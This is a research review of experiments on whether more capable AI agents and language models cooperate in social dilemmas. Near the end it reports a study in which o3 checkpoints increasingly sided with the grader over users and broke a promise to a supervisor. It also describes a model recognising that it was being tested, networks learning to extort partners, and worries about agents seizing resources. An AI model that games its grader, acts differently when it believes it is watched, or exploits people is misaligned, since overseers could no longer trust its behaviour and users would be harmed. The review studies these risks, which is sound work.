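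Human behaviour also gives some reason to doubt that capable agents must be single-minded maximisers. This is only limited reassurance, because an agent with many goals also benefits from survival and resources. How it treats people depends on whether its goals include concern for them, and whether that concern is strong enough to hold when other goals conflict with it.

How much weight to give the human record depends on where AI systems get their goals. If language models acquire lasting values from human writing, we should take both abolition and conquest seriously as evidence about what these models might do, but we should give both much less weight if later training replaces those values.

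## Whether more capable AI systems cooperate more

Evidence from human evolution doesn't settle how a capable machine would treat others, but researchers can study this directly by putting artificial agents in social dilemmas. These experiments show no general tendency for more capable agents to cooperate more. More capable agents are often better at working out which choice benefits them most, but whether that choice is to cooperate depends on the game. How a developer trained a model often affects its cooperation more than its capability does.

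### Larger networks in two video games

Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, trained pairs of neural networks to play two games. In Gathering, two players collect apples and can fire a beam at each other. A player hit twice is out of the game for a while, which earns the shooter nothing directly but leaves it all the apples. In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey, and both earn more if they are close together when one catches it.

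Agents with larger networks fired at rivals more often in Gathering but hunted together more often in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues explain both results by the larger networks' greater capacity to learn difficult behaviour, whether harmful or helpful. Hitting a moving rival takes more skill than picking apples, and coordinating a hunt takes more skill than hunting alone.

Agents that gave more weight to future rewards defected more in both games, although caring about the future usually supports cooperation when two people exchange favours. In Gathering, this was probably because removing a rival takes time now but brings more apples later. When apples were very plentiful, even these agents left each other alone.

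These networks were tiny and far from generally intelligent. But they weren't trained on human text, so unlike language models, they couldn't have learned human social norms from it.

### Reasoning and free-riding

Early experiments with language models gave little sign that more capable models were more cooperative. *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2023) had GPT-4 play ten-round prisoner's dilemmas. When a partner defected once and then cooperated in every later round, GPT-4 never cooperated again. It became more forgiving when told that the partner could make mistakes. But when told that the partner would defect only once, it defected in all ten rounds, which earned it the most points. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 were more cooperative than people, while the newer Llama 3 exploited its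 partners unless they always cooperated.

*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) tested the effect of reasoning more directly. In its public goods game, four players each have 100 points and either keep them or put them in a shared pot. The pot doubles and everyone gets an equal share. Each contribution returns only 50 points to the player who made it, but if all four contribute, each ends up with 200.

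GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 trials when it answered at once. When the researchers made it work through 15 steps first, it contributed in 33 percent. This comparison has the advantage of using the same model throughout. But GPT-4o wrote the steps itself, and in one example the last step was to "ensure self-interest", so the procedure may have pushed it towards keeping the points.

Li and Shirado also compared ordinary models with related ones trained to reason at length. Each model played each game once per trial, for 100 trials.

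| Model without and with extended reasoning | Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma | Cooperation in the public goods game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | 95%, then 16% | 96%, then 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash Thinking | 96%, then 3% | 100%, then 2% |
| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | 3%, then 0% | 23%, then 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off and on | 100%, then 96% | 99%, then 93% |

With extended reasoning, cooperation fell in every pair, but Claude's fell very little, and DeepSeek's V3 rarely cooperated even without it. So the effect of reasoning on cooperation varies between models.

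Free-riding lowered earnings when the same players met repeatedly. Over ten rounds, groups of four o1 players earned an average of 740 points, while groups of four GPT-4o players earned 3,932. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by taking advantage of GPT-4o's contributions, but its free-riding reduced everyone's earnings, including its own.

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) had seven copies of each model play 15 rounds of a public goods game. In each round, every copy chose whether to join a group whose members could reward or punish one another. The prompts didn't specify a goal. Llama 3.3 70B contributed an average of 18.7 of its 20 tokens, about the same as the 18.3 that people had contributed in an earlier experiment. The reasoning model o1-mini contributed an average of 5.4, and it often justified giving nothing by saying this would maximise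 its own payoff.

But another reasoning model, o3-mini, contributed more at higher reasoning settings, averaging 9.3 tokens at the lowest, 11.1 at the middle one and 12.6 at the highest. The researchers ran the highest setting only once, so the trend is uncertain, but it gives some reason to doubt that more reasoning always makes a model more selfish.

### Managing a shared resource

More capable models did better when acting selfishly would also hurt them later. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation in which five copies of a language model share a lake with up to 100 tons of fish. Each month the copies privately decide how much to catch, and afterwards they can talk. The remaining fish then double, up to 100 tons. If each copy catches 10 tons a month, the lake recovers fully. If each catches 12, the stock falls to 80 tons after one month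 and 40 after two, which is too little for a third catch of 60 tons.

Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models on this and two similar problems, involving a pasture and a polluted river. GPT-4o kept the resource going for a full year in 53 percent of runs, Claude 3 Opus in 47 percent and GPT-4 in 7 percent. Small models such as Llama 3 8B never did, and usually exhausted the resource in the first month. They averaged 20 units each, but could have collected 120 over the year by taking less at a time.

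Two findings suggest that the weaker models failed mainly because they couldn't foresee the results of their choices. Models that were better at working out what others believed kept the resource going longer, and models did better when the prompt told them how much everyone could take before the resource began to shrink. According to *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025), that prompt gives the exact threshold, so it supplies a calculation as well as a moral reminder.

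This resembles the finding that people who do well on reasoning tests are better at maintaining cooperation that benefits them. It doesn't show that the more capable models cared more about the others. Their cooperation was also fragile. When the researchers added a newcomer told to maximise its own profit, GPT-4o's success rate fell from 53 to 33 percent.

### The models of 2026

The largest recent comparison found that cooperation had risen in one company's models and fallen in another's. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. The models were similarly good at coordination and strategic reasoning, but their cooperation rates in games such as the prisoner's dilemma ranged from 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. A model's developer was a better predictor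 of its cooperation than its size, generation or reasoning ability.

| Models, from older to newer | Cooperation |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini, GPT-4.1 Mini, GPT-5 Mini | 50.3%, 38.5%, 6.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, 2.5 Flash, 3 Flash | 8.3%, 28.5%, 56.8% |

Newer models are generally more capable, so a general link between capability and cooperation should have moved both rows in the same direction.

Comparing small and large models of about the same age gives more support to the claim that more capable systems cooperate more. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated about 40 percent of the time and Anthropic's larger models about 70 percent. GPT-5.4 reached 48 percent, far above GPT-5 Mini. But the comparison isn't quite fair, because the smaller models played against one another as well as against fixed strategies, while the largest played only fixed strategies. A model that reciprocates will appear more cooperative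 when its opponents cooperate more. Affonso also ran the largest models only once in each setting.

Models with similar average cooperation rates could behave very differently at the end of a game. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in more than half of its games in each of the first nine rounds, but never in the tenth and last round, when its partner could no longer retaliate. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 57 percent of the time in the last round, compared with 10 to 20 percent for people. Affonso suggests that the Claude models may value cooperation for its own sake, but accepts that they may not have applied the reasoning that favours defecting at the end.

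De Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, compared two generations of models in 20-round prisoner's dilemmas against scripted partners. Each model was told before the game whether its partner's reputation was good, bad or unknown, and was shown a picture of the partner's facial expression after each round. The older models cooperated in 43 to 57 percent of rounds on average, and more often with partners who had a good reputation, played generously or showed cooperative emotions. The newer models, Claude 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, relied more on reputation and on how the partner played.

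The researchers added a game in which cooperating is the best choice whatever the partner does. The newer models almost always cooperated in it, while the older ones sometimes failed to, which suggests they hadn't fully understood the payoffs. But in the dilemma itself, some of the newer models kept cooperating to the end, while others regularly defected in the last round.

### Rules that make cooperation pay

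*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in four social dilemmas, telling them to maximise their own points. When the models played only once, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and a small Qwen model nearly always defected, while the older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in three of the four games. Gemini nearly always defected with or without reasoning, so reasoning alone no longer explains the difference.

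The researchers then tested versions of the games with different rules. In some, the same players met repeatedly, with an 80 percent chance of another round, or players met new partners whose records they could see. In others, players could let a mediator choose for them or sign contracts that paid partners for cooperating. The table gives average earnings on a scale where 0 percent is what players get if everyone defects and 100 percent is what they get if everyone cooperates. The last column shows the results of a simulation in which users gradually switched to the models that earned most.

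| Rule | Average earnings | After users switch models |
|---|---|---|
| Single game | 7% | 2% |
| New partners with visible records | 23–32% | Not calculated |
| Same partner repeatedly | 59% | 99% |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | 100% |

Competition between models eliminated cooperation in the single game but made it nearly perfect under the other rules the researchers simulated. Competition can therefore favour cooperative AI systems, as long as something makes cheating unprofitable, whereas Hendrycks argues that it favours selfish ones. In the prisoner's dilemma the researchers used, helping takes 1 point from the helper and gives the partner 2, so repeated favours benefit the helper if the chance of another round is at least one half, and here it was 80 percent. Mediators and contracts work only if players can't break the agreement, and the software ensured that they couldn't.

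Giving a model more memory doesn't always make it cooperate more. In *The Memory Curse* (2026), GPT-OSS-20B cooperated in 87 percent of prisoner's dilemma rounds when given no history, 99 percent when given one past round and 25 percent when given 80. Three other models cooperated almost every time, regardless of how much history they were given.

### Agents that learn to read each other

The most encouraging evidence comes from Agüera y Arcas's group at Google. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026), small networks trained to play 100-round prisoner's dilemmas for their own points ended up cooperating with one another. Each network played half its games against another learning network and half against a random fixed strategy, defined by how likely it was to cooperate after each possible outcome. Nobody told the network which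 kind of partner it had.

The researchers found that because its partners varied so much, a network learned to infer each partner's strategy during the game and adjust to it. But adjusting leaves a player open to extortion, because a partner can cooperate just often enough to keep it cooperating and cheat the rest of the time. When two networks that had learned to extort played each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation until both mostly cooperated.

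Both networks defected when the researchers then changed the set-up in either of two ways. In one version, they trained the networks only against another learner, without the fixed strategies. In the other, they told each network what kind of partner it faced instead of letting it infer this. Modelling a partner therefore helped only under particular training conditions, and more information made the networks less cooperative.

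In a further, less reassuring experiment, a network trained against a partner that could adapt within a game but could no longer learn between games. The network learned to extort that partner and took the larger share of the points. Cooperation emerged when each side could put pressure on the other. An AI system that understood people very well, while they had little influence over it, would be more like the extorting network.

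Similar agents may also have another reason to cooperate. The theoretical paper *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) argues that an agent able to predict its own actions can also reason about others that run similar algorithms. If it expects such a partner to choose as it does, it has a reason to cooperate even without a threat of punishment. *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026) tested all 276 pairings of 23 language models and found more cooperation between models with similar internal representations. The reason may simply be that similar models can predict each other more easily. In either case, this kind of cooperation might not extend to people, because they think quite differently from language models.

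### Whose wishes a model serves

An agent can cooperate with one party at another's expense. A model that defects against the other players in *CoopEval*, for example, is following its instruction to maximise its own points. So we also need to ask whose wishes a capable model will serve, which training can change.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run. The run used reinforcement learning to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training. The researchers wanted to know whether the model was trying to do what people wanted or to satisfy the grader, the automated process that scored its work. These two aims usually lead to the same behaviour, so the researchers had to create situations where they conflicted.

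Researchers trained copies of each version of the model on thousands of invented documents. One set implied that the grader rewarded finishing tasks while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other implied the reverse. They then gave the model a coding task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
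|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

The later version was more honest than the earlier one when it believed that honesty would score well, and much less honest when it believed that honesty would score badly. A test that rewarded honesty would have made the training look like a success. In 14 coding tests, the tendency to side with the grader against users or developers also rose on average during the training run, though not equally in every test.

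This doesn't show that greater capability causes the change, because the same training produced both. A version of gpt-oss-120b that others had trained to cheat on tests shifted its behaviour towards the grader's supposed preferences by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. This suggests that the training itself contributes to the change. The results also don't describe the released o3, which had further training.

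### Limits of the evidence

None of the language-model experiments directly measures default cooperativeness, because developers had already trained every model to behave in particular ways. Li and Shirado suggest that models like GPT-4o are generous partly because people rewarded considerate answers during training. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) gives some support to the idea that such generosity is a habit, because two models' choices seem to have depended little on whether they would meet the same partner again. People cooperated in 56 percent of rounds with a fixed partner but only 29 percent when partners kept changing. A Qwen model cooperated in every round either way, and a Gemma model's rate fell only from 93 to 88 percent.

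Selfishness could also come from training. Tewolde and colleagues speculate that even models without a reasoning mode now defect because developers train them on reasoning written by other models. To isolate the effect of capability, researchers would have to make a model more capable without changing anything else about its training. Comparing commercial models can't isolate that effect, because new versions usually differ from old ones in many ways.

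The prisoner's dilemma is also among the most widely discussed games in economics, and models' training data presumably includes a great deal about it. Akata and colleagues replaced "cooperate" and "defect" with letters, as did Affonso, but a model can still recognise the payoffs. A model that defects in a single game may just be repeating the textbook answer. The models in *CoopEval* did best in the prisoner's dilemma, perhaps because it is simple or because it appears so often in their training data.

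Models may also realise that someone is testing them. Højmark and colleagues describe a case in which GPT-5.5 noticed that a grader and a user had conflicting preferences, treated the conflict as a test, and wrote the code in the style the user preferred. A game for points between anonymous players is even easier to recognise as an experiment. A model might cooperate because it expects the researchers to approve, or defect because it thinks they are testing its knowledge of game theory.

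The stakes are also low. Points have no value outside the game, and losing doesn't lead to a model's shutdown or retraining. The rules also keep the players roughly equal, since in most of the games nobody can seize another player's points or stop them from playing. Many AI safety researchers worry about situations where one side can take the other's resources and stop it from acting. Gathering comes closest to this of the experiments here, because a player can remove a rival and take all the apples. Agents with larger networks tried to do this more often.
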